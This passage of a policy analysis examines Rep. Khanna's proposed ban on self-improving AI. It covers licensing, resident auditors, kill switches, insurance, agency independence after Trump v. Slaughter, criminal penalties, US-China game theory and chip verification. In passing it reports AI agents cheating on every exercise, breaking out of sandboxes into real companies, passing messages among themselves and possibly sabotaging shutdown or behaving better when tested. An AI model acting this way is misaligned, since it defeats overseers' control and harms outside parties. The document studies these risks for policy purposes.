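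Stan's account mentions no deadline for the agency's decision. If the lab normally produces a model every six months and the agency takes four months to review an application, the cycle could stretch to ten months. Congress could set a deadline, but it would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. If the application then counts as approved, an understaffed agency would license models that nobody had examined. If it counts as refused, a shortage of staff would prolong the ban. Automatic refusal fits a moratorium better, but it gives opponents of the technology a reason to underfund the agency.

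The summary also doesn't specify who would pay for the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers much of its budget from the companies it regulates, through service charges and annual fees. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC's chairman for a breakdown of those charges. The same system would be awkward for an AI agency with only four large payers, since it would lose perhaps a quarter of its income if one lab stopped developing frontier models.

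Hiring would be harder than funding. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic's sale of shares made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each, while most federal salaries stop just below $200,000 a year. Even an established regulator like the NRC struggles to plan its staffing. *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, calls on the NRC to assess its workforce needs better as it prepares for a large increase in license applications.

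If the agency refused Heron a license, the lab could probably go to court even if the bill didn't mention appeals. General federal law lets a company challenge an agency's final decision as arbitrary, or ask a judge to end an unreasonable delay. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress left "self-improvement" undefined, judges might decide what it means, unless the bill expressly gave the agency that power.

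### Testing and shutdown standards

Once training produces a working model, the lab would test it under agency standards for sandboxes, air gaps and kill switches. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world. An air gap would have prevented the break-ins by Anthropic's models and kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, though those agents could still have passed messages to one another inside the company.

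Air gaps make some tests less realistic. Customers will want Heron to browse websites and send emails, so testers would have to build an imitation internet. If the imitation is poor, Heron may recognize the test and behave better than it would in the real world. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they took real companies for simulated ones.

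Rep. Lieu's office argues that powerful systems may resist human intervention and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. The Lieu–Moran bill would require a kill switch that lets a developer stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down fully, Tom's Hardware reports. The developer would have 15 days to report serious incidents, including sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, to the Department of Homeland Security.

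Khanna's agency could adopt similar requirements, but it would need to add a time limit. OpenAI's agents took about four hours to work out how to cheat on every exercise, and a switch that required a meeting of senior executives might take longer. A switch at the lab also wouldn't reach a copy of Heron running elsewhere, which is presumably why the summary includes controls to keep models from escaping.

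An inspector can test a kill switch by using it, but deciding whether Heron itself is safe enough is much harder. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks testing internal models before labs use them to build successors is more practical than banning self-improvement outright. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model had met them. Lorica is wary of new regulation in general, but the bill's supporters need to answer these questions too. Khanna's plan would have the agency both write the standards and license the models.

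The Commerce Department already has a small testing center, which would also do the monitoring under the bill from Rep. Whitesides's office. Khanna's bill could move the center's staff to the new agency so that it wouldn't have to start from nothing.

### Auditors inside the lab

While Heron was in training, independent auditors would work inside the lab and report directly to the agency. They would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who have worked at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. The NRC has more than a hundred of these inspectors, with at least two at each plant. The inspectors visit control rooms, read the operators' logs and watch staff run the equipment.

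Resident inspectors can go anywhere in a plant and watch any activity, according to an NRC article reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2017). They also work some nights and weekends, and go to the control room when something goes wrong. They report their findings to the plant's management, and the NRC can send experts back to check that the company has fixed the problem. The inspectors don't run the plant, but the NRC can order it to shut down.

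An inspector who spends years among the same people may start to share their views. The NRC (2022) therefore limits a posting to seven years, discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees, and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with the staff.

Khanna's summary specifies where the auditors would work and whom they would report to, but not how many there would be, what they could see, whether they could halt a training run, or who would employ them. If the lab hired and paid a private auditing firm, the firm would risk losing a rich client each time it reported a fault. If the government employed the inspectors, the lab could still cover the cost, but it would pay the agency, which would then pay the inspectors. California legislators are considering the private version in the Assure Act, which would place third-party auditors in major AI companies (Washenko,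 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

Two auditors per lab would be far too few. An auditor who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July would need about 1,170 hours, or seven months of full-time work. METR's team needed eleven weeks just to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing. Auditors would have to use AI to read most of the records and would need a way to check the AI.

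Giving auditors access would also be more contentious at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant. Most reactors follow published designs, but a lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and an auditor who understood them could later join a competitor. The agency could require a waiting period first, but that would make it even harder to recruit people who could earn far more at a lab.

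### A license to deploy

The lab now applies to deploy Heron. The summary doesn't define "deploy", which could mean a public release or any use, including by the lab's own engineers. A lab may use a model internally for months before customers see it. If a deployment license covered only public release, the lab could use Heron during those months to help build its successor. The ban on self-improvement might prevent that, but only if it defined self-improvement broadly enough.

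Labs also change their models after release. If every change needed a new license, the agency would receive a constant stream of applications, and a lab might delay an urgent safety fix while it waited. If changes never needed one, the lab could license a weak version of Heron and then improve it. Congress could borrow a compromise from nuclear law, which lets a plant's operator make minor changes without permission but requires it to apply for a license amendment when a change could significantly affect safety.

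The plan is poorly suited to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. OpenAI, Google and xAI have released models this way. If Heron's weights were public, the lab could not use its kill switch to shut down copies on other people's machines. Users could also train away its safeguards.

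The agency could refuse to license open-weight frontier models, or allow their release only after long testing in closed form. A refusal would protect the kill switch but hurt universities and small companies that rely on free models. Someone would also have to decide who counts as the deployer of a published model. If a hospital downloads Heron and removes one of its restrictions, the hospital might be running an unauthorized system even though the original release was legal.

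### Insurance before release

Liability insurance pays people a company has harmed, up to a limit. The summary calls for "extensive" coverage, in Stan's words, but doesn't specify a limit.

Suppose Heron has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The average yearly loss is

$100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million.

Insurers call this the pure premium. It covers only expected claims, so a real policy always costs more. Even so, $10 million is trivial for a company like Anthropic, which Kornbluh reports went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

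Nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is the right figure. If an insurer thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the pure premium rises to about $50 million, because the higher chance accounts for nearly all of the average. Experts' forecasts suggest the premium could be higher still. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate is a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050, or roughly 4% a year. If one in ten such disasters caused a $100 billion loss, and the four labs shared the risk equally, each lab's yearly chance of causing that loss would be about 1 in 1,000 and its pure premium would be about $100 million.

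The insurer must also be able to pay. If it set aside the full $100 billion for Heron and its investors wanted an extra 3% a year for the risk, that alone would cost $3 billion a year, or 300 times the original pure premium. Insurers usually avoid this cost by covering thousands of houses or cars that are unlikely to be damaged at once, so the same capital can back many policies. But there are only a few frontier models, and one flaw could affect them all. The $100 billion is also about a tenth of the combined capital of American property and casualty insurers, and few of them would risk so much on one customer.

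Some insurers are already trying to avoid much smaller AI risks. In 2025, companies including Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies. If no insurer would cover Heron, the insurance requirement would amount to a ban, even if the agency considered Heron safe. Some supporters might welcome that because they think no one should take a risk too large to insure, but it would give a few private companies a veto over the whole industry.

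Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, far less than a serious accident might cost, and utilities would not build without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added government coverage and capped the industry's liability. Under the current version, each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that, the law commits Congress to decide how to compensate the victims.

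A pool like this gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. AI labs would have to contribute much more each than nuclear operators do, because the country has more than 90 reactors but only a few frontier labs. To cover a $100 billion loss after the first $500 million, four labs would have to pledge about $25 billion each, which the most valuable ones could probably afford. The nuclear pool would not cover a $100 billion loss, and Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over that amount. Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy because the public bears the risk above it.

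No version of this can cover extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim or pay it. The prospect of such a loss also would not deter a lab in proportion to the harm, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, whether its model kills a million people or everyone.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk the company took. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe that might leave no one alive to collect damages. This works only if smaller accidents tend to come before the catastrophe, and if juries can estimate a danger that experts disagree about.

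### Did licensing stifle nuclear power?

The comparison with nuclear power also supplies one of the main arguments against the plan, which is that an agency will refuse too much because it gets blamed for an accident but not for the benefits it prevents. Critics of the NRC often note that no reactor first proposed to it after its founding in 1975 produced electricity until 2023. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited almost four years for a license, and their final cost was more than double the original estimate. Meanwhile, the country burned coal, which kills people through air pollution.

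Defenders reply that licensing was only one cause. Utilities canceled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates were high. MIT researchers found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in construction costs, and that falling productivity on building sites was another large cause. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but companies have finished only two, so a shortage of licenses can't explain why the other twelve weren't completed.

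The reply is convincing about the last two decades but less convincing about earlier ones, when new safety rules sometimes forced utilities to rebuild half-finished plants. The government has since accepted part of the criticism. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the NRC has proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. An executive order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

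Delay would probably hurt AI companies more than utilities. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a four-year wait is short compared with its useful life, while Heron might be out of date in a year. But the agency would be licensing a handful of rich companies whose products are in strong demand, and they could afford a slow, expensive process better than most utilities could. A licensing system for AI could work, but only if each decision took weeks or a few months, and the NRC has never worked nearly that fast.

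### Could the agency be independent?

In June, Khanna called for an AI regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and stressed that it should be independent. On 29 June, the Supreme Court removed most of what made such agencies independent.

*Trump v. Slaughter* began when President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these grounds in his letters to them, and instead wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the statute violated the Constitution. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the decision that had protected commissioners since 1935.

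The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to fire the officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that issuing binding rules, judging cases against companies in-house and suing on the government's behalf all count as exercising executive power. An agency that wrote safety rules and licensed Heron would almost certainly be exercising executive power too.

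The NRC, Khanna's model for an independent regulator, is probably no longer independent either. The justices did not rule on it directly, but the dissenters named it among the agencies whose leaders the president could now dismiss, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Scott Segal, an energy lawyer at Bracewell (2026), thinks the NRC has exactly the functions that the majority assigned to the president. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats NRC commissioners as officials the president can already dismiss at will.

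The Federal Reserve kept its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, five justices relied on a long American tradition of keeping central banking away from politics. An AI agency has no such tradition. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt, but their objection does not exempt an AI agency.

This is a serious problem for Khanna's ban, because one official's approval could end it. Kornbluh reports that Trump told an audience in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. A president with that view could appoint an administrator to approve every application, and fire any administrator who refused. The Court would answer that voters can hold a president responsible for such a decision but cannot vote out a commissioner. That is a reasonable argument about an agency that could halt an industry, but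 it is less reassuring when a mistake could become irreversible before the next election.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, before an agency acts. Suppose an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to license a model. Then at least one member of the other party would have to agree. If the president fired both opposition members, the remaining three could not license anything, and the ban would stay in force. But if the same rule applied to every decision, those three couldn't order a lab to stop either. Congress could solve that by requiring four votes to permit something and only two to halt it.

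Congress could also write the safety tests into the law itself. The administrator would then need evidence that Heron had passed them, whatever the president wanted. But this would be hard to enforce in court. A lab that the agency turned down could easily sue, while a member of the public who thought the agency too lenient might struggle to show that the decision had injured them personally, as federal courts require.

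The auditors might be easier to protect from being fired than the agency's leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices left open whether a president can directly fire lower officials whom an agency head appoints. An auditor with a secure job could at least keep recording what happened in the lab, though a politically loyal administrator could ignore the reports.

### What an employee could go to prison for

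Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and for knowingly deploying an unauthorized system. Stan's account doesn't specify prison terms or fines. It also doesn't mention executives who might order such an act, but federal law already treats a person who orders a crime as guilty of it.

In American criminal law, "knowingly" usually means that a person knew the facts that made the act a crime, whether or not she knew the act was illegal. An engineer who releases Heron because a colleague has shown her a forged license doesn't know that Heron is unlicensed, so she is innocent. An engineer who suspects the license is missing and purposely avoids checking can still be guilty, because courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

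The word "unauthorized" complicates this, because whether Heron is authorized depends partly on the law. Suppose the engineer knows that the license covers Heron 1.0 and mistakenly believes it also covers Heron 1.1. *Liparota v. United States* (1985) would help her. In that case, the Supreme Court sided with a restaurant owner who had bought food stamps illegally, because prosecutors had to prove he knew the purchase was unauthorized. But in a 1971 case about shipping dangerous acids, the Court held that ignorance of the rules was no excuse, since anyone who handles such materials should expect regulation. Prosecutors would argue that the 1971 ruling fits better than *Liparota*, because people who work with frontier models should also expect regulation.

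The other offense could apply to people doing legitimate work. An engineer who wants to find out what a criminal could do with Heron has to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. She may also have to disable the main kill switch to test whether a backup works. She knows what she is doing in both cases, so adding "knowingly" to this offense would not protect her. Testers do this work routinely, and deterring them would make models less safe.

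Congress could exempt tests that the lab has approved in writing and reported to an auditor beforehand. Nuclear law is a possible model, since it punishes people who knowingly interrupt a plant's operation through unauthorized use of its controls, which doesn't cover authorized tests. But the exemption shouldn't cover everything a lab calls a test. Anthropic had switched off its cyber safeguards for legitimate exercises when its models entered real companies' systems. The exemption should therefore require the engineer to confirm that the sandbox is closed before turning off any safeguards.

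A narrower offense would punish only people who disable a safeguard to evade oversight. That would protect honest testers, but prosecutors would have to prove a motive, and it would not cover an engineer who turns off logging for a week because it slows her experiments. Civil fines on the company might suit her case better than a prison sentence.

### A new crime against humanity

The act would make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations, and this crime would carry the most severe penalty. The best-known definition of crimes against humanity is in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States signed the treaty in 2000 but never joined the court.

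Federal law has no general offense called a crime against humanity. Senator Dick Durbin proposed one in 2009, but Congress did not pass it. Federal law does punish genocide, torture and war crimes. Genocide is the closest of these to what Khanna describes, because war crimes require an armed conflict and torture requires an official's involvement.

| | Rome Statute: crimes against humanity | US law: genocide | Khanna's summary |
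|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Murder, extermination and other listed acts | Killing or seriously harming members of a group | Deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations |
| Victims | Any civilian population | A national, ethnic, racial or religious group | Civilian populations |
| Setting | A widespread or systematic attack that follows a state's or organization's policy | None required | Not specified |
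| State of mind | Intent, and knowledge of the attack | Intent to destroy the group, at least in substantial part | Not specified |

Suppose Heron's developers ignore warnings and release it to beat a competitor, and it spreads a pathogen that kills a million people. This would almost certainly not be a crime against humanity under the Rome Statute, because nobody directed an attack at anyone, and it would not be genocide under American law, because the developers did not intend to destroy a group. Prosecutors could still bring ordinary homicide charges, but homicide laws were not written for deaths on this scale.

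Khanna's clause could fill that gap, depending on the state of mind it requires. If prosecutors had to prove that the developers intended mass killing, the clause would not cover the recklessness that people worried about AI fear. Without any state-of-mind requirement, an engineer who followed every rule could be convicted of one of the worst crimes in law because of an unforeseeable failure. Requiring proof of recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, is a sensible middle ground. Courts could judge recklessness partly by what the developers had told the agency when they applied for a license.

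Crimes against humanity have historically involved deliberate campaigns against civilians, so a recklessness standard would still depart from the term's usual meaning. Other countries might refuse to extradite someone charged with such a crime over an accident. Congress could avoid this problem by creating a separate offense of reckless mass killing with the same penalty.

The clause might also apply to the government. Kornbluh cites tests by the evaluator Vals in which leading models chose civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat. If a military commander deployed such a model and it wiped out a town, the summary's wording would cover the commander as well as the lab. Congress would have to decide whether it intended that, and the Pentagon would probably ask for an exemption.

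## Would an American ban work without China?

An American ban would not bind Chinese labs. Critics argue that if the United States banned self-improving AI and China did not, China would take the lead, and Americans would face the same dangers with less power over them. Politicians in both parties share some of this worry. At a Senate hearing in June, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country must not let China gain a technological edge in AI, while the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, objected to the number of American chips going there (IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" (Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026)).

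Khanna accepts part of the objection. According to IANS, he told his December hearing that if America lost the race, "the Chinese surveillance state will become the global norm."

### Race or restrain

Game theory helps show when the objection holds. Suppose the United States and China can each race toward self-improving AI or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 6 points from slower, shared progress. If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race and keep control, each gets 3, because both have rushed and neither has a lead. If racing ends in loss of control, both get −100. Assume for now that loss of control is equally likely whether one country races or both do.

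If America races alone at a 1% risk, its average score is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. The table shows America's other scores, and China's are the same with the two countries' roles swapped.

| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | America's choice | Score if China restrains | Score if China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Restrain | 6 | −1 |
| 1% | Race | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | Restrain | 6 | −10 |
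| 10% | Race | −1 | −7.3 |

At 1%, America does better by racing, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and score about 2 each, instead of the 6 each they would get if neither raced. In this prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would help both countries, but each would gain by secretly breaking it. A ban by America alone would leave America worse off.

At a 10% risk, America does better by holding back if China does too, because racing is a bad gamble even for a country that races alone. Neither side would then want to cheat on an agreement. But if China races anyway, America scores slightly higher by racing too, since the danger is there regardless. Each country therefore wants to hold back only if it is confident that the other will. With these scores, cheating stops being the better choice once the risk passes about 3.6%. The scores are invented, so that figure means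 little, but any scores with the same general pattern would produce a threshold.

The result also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racing country adds its own 10% risk, for a total of about 20%. If China races, America now gets −17.6 by racing and −10 by restraining, so it should restrain anyway. The case for a ban by America alone therefore requires both that the risk is high and that American racing adds to it. The second premise is fairly plausible, because American labs are ahead and would probably reach dangerous systems first, but it is weaker if Chinese labs would reach them a few months later anyway.

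Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, made a similar distinction in testimony to Khanna's committee. He argued that America could win the commercial race in AI, but that the race to superintelligence could only be "survived". He was open to a deal with China if both sides could verify it. Khanna wants to stay ahead of China and also to pause self-improving AI, which fits the same distinction, with ordinary AI as the low-risk game and self-improving AI as the high-risk one.

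The two governments may disagree about the risk. If Beijing puts the risk at 1%, it will race even if Washington puts it at 10%, so an American president needs to know what Chinese leaders believe.

### How big is the American lead?

Chinese labs are close behind American ones, judging by their models. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) wrote that they may be only three to six months behind the leading American labs. Bessent says their models can be "80%, 90% as powerful".

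The gap in computing power is much wider. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. The US figure is equivalent to about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would put Huawei's at roughly 70,000 to 140,000. Feith also said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

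One reason Chinese labs can be only months behind with so few Huawei chips is that they also use Nvidia chips, some of them in other countries. Another is distillation, which means training a model to copy another model's capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Members of Congress have a political interest in that conclusion, but distillation is a real technique and costs little.

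If the committee is right, the China objection is somewhat weaker, because a lab that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and a ban halves their pace, roughly undoing the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. If Chinese labs keep their current pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. If their pace also halves, because there are fewer new American models to copy, the lead stays at six months. The actual effect would probably fall between these two cases.

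Chinese labs might also pull ahead by building self-improving AI themselves. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither remark shows that a Chinese lab is close to succeeding.

### Chips and the terms of the bill

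If the United States held back, export controls could help preserve its lead by keeping Chinese labs short of chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would gain from stricter controls, but the figures on computing power support its view.

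American policy on chips has pulled in two directions. Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25% of the profits, a plan that witnesses at a House hearing opposed, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. In November 2026 his administration closed another route. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which gave them the computing power without importing anything. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

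Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If other Chinese labs are in the same position, the rule could offset much of the ground American labs would lose under a moratorium. But companies have a reason to exaggerate the damage if they want the controls lifted, and a reason to hide it from investors.

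Controls can also strain relations with China. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said new chip curbs would test the two countries' improved relations. In the longer run, controls encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for American officials to count than Nvidia's.

The summary of Khanna's bill calls for enforceable international agreements, targeted export controls, and a new agency with power over the chips that frontier models depend on. "Targeted" might mean controls aimed at labs that build dangerous systems rather than at every Chinese buyer. The United States could then offer to relax the controls on any lab that accepted inspections. At home, the agency would need a register of large chip clusters and their owners to enforce the ban. The United States would also need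 the register to convince China that it was keeping its side of a deal.

Congress can't make the agreements itself. The president negotiates with foreign governments, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The bill could tell the administration to seek an agreement, but a court would be very unlikely to force a reluctant president to sign one.

Stan's account of the summary mentions no condition tied to what China does, so American labs would have to stop first. Congress could instead let the president suspend the ban on evidence that a Chinese lab was close to self-improving AI. This would better fit the high-risk game, in which each side restrains itself only if the other does. But it would also make it easy for a president who dislikes the ban to suspend it, because evidence about a secret foreign project is nearly always ambiguous. To guard against this, Congress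 could require the intelligence agencies to give it the evidence before the suspension began.

### Khanna's appeals to China

Before he announced the bill, Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to voluntarily join American labs in slowing work on more advanced systems until safeguards caught up. None answered by his deadline of 22 September, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence that they want to race, because a Chinese company has little to gain by answering an opposition politician in a foreign legislature and might need Beijing's permission to reply.

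On 23 September, the committee's Democrats held a virtual shadow hearing on a possible agreement with China. A shadow hearing is one that the minority party organizes without the committee's power to compel testimony. One witness was Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible use of AI. She urged companies to govern AI from design through use, and cited simulations in which ordinary deployments of AI agents escalated into crises (Revell, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*, 2026).

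Vogel's simulations support the idea that the United States and China share an interest in safety, since both are deploying agents widely. Her claim that good governance doesn't slow innovation is less helpful to Khanna. It may be true of testing and record-keeping, but a moratorium is meant to slow one kind of innovation. At the same hearing, Khanna set out his five principles for a treaty.

Other Democrats were also pressing Trump before Xi's visit. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) shows that some wanted talks, as Khanna did. Senate Democrats concentrated on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

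After the hearing Khanna wrote to the three Chinese companies again, in letters that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats announced on 29 September. As IANS describes them, the letters cover five subjects:

- **Self-improvement.** Are the companies building systems that can recursively improve themselves, or do they intend to, and what would keep people in control?
- **AGI and superintelligence.** What are their plans and timelines?
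- **Kill switches.** Are they developing ways to disable a highly advanced system if people lose control of it?
- **Testing.** Do they test models in air-gapped environments before release, and screen them for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons?
- **Verification.** Would they join American and Chinese working groups on technology for checking compliance, and would they admit independent inspectors?

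American labs have not fully answered some of these questions in public either. The letters also accuse the companies of involvement in human rights abuses, censorship, support for China's military and illicit distillation. Khanna may well believe all of this, but a Chinese executive could hardly send a friendly reply to such accusations. He was perhaps also writing for a second audience, because he told the companies that each refusal would "only strengthen the case for a binding and enforceable AI treaty".

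Khanna also wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to request two formal assessments. One would examine how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and the other what Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand about catastrophic AI risks, including misalignment. The second addresses the biggest unknown in the game above, because a treaty is far easier to reach with a government that already fears the technology. He also urged the agencies to develop ways to monitor China's frontier labs.

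### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents agreed to much less than a treaty. To prepare, Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where they discussed rogue AI agents and AI-assisted attacks by non-state groups. After Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they had agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

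The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", and its next round was due by November. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House did not define an incident. This is a serious gap because it is unclear whether Washington would have to report it if OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese company, and whether it would have to do so during the attack or could wait until its lawyers had finished their review.

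An incident channel can still be useful without a treaty. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the channel wouldn't stop either country from building such an agent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and within days Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

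Trump's position moved slightly in November. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". Bessent explained that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That principle is worthwhile, but it does not restrict how labs build models. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

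By December, Khanna had accepted that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in office. He proposed quicker steps, beginning with a joint effort to protect the internet from AI cyberattacks. He argued that anyone can download China's leading models, which have fewer safeguards against misuse than American ones, but that an internet collapse would hurt China as much as the United States. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports a similar argument from Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its water systems any more than Americans do.

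### What does Beijing want?

Chinese official statements on AI are now closer to Khanna's position than to Trump's. Four days before Trump's remark about guardrails, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might pursue goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the starkest warning about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication.

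But the article does not call for slowing down, and readers disagree about whether it reflects a change of policy or only the journal's own view. Xi's call for human control doesn't commit China to inspections or to a pause on self-improvement. China also has far fewer chips, which gives it an obvious reason to favor cooperation, particularly if the United States would end export controls in return. The full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

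An agreement can work even if China's motives are selfish. The Soviet Union and the United States signed arms treaties while each was trying to gain an advantage, and they relied on being able to catch each other cheating.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

Countries could start verifying an AI agreement by tracking chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. Each country would declare how many chips it had and where, and inspectors would check the declarations against factory records and the serial numbers in data centers.

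A chip's response time can also help prove its location. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometers, so the chip must be within 600 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in Shanghai. The Chip Security Act, a bill from 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips that American companies export. These checks would not help with Huawei's chips unless China agreed to install something similar.

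Inspectors could use satellites and electricity records to look for undeclared data centers, since the largest AI sites use as much power as a city and need huge cooling systems. Once inside, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and put seals on the equipment. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

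Inspectors need to know what jobs the chips are running as well as how many chips there are, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Thousands of chips training a large model must exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a customer alone. Inspectors could measure traffic between groups of chips, or limit the cables connecting them. They could also have the operator log each job, then rerun a random sample and check whether the results match the log. If 1% of the logged work is false and inspectors rerun 300 random pieces, the chance that they miss all the false ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

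Rerunning a job requires the model's weights and training code, which are a lab's most valuable secrets, so the two countries would need a closed facility that neither could use to steal from the other. Khanna wants joint technical working groups to solve problems like this, and they could start before any treaty exists.

### MIRI's draft treaty

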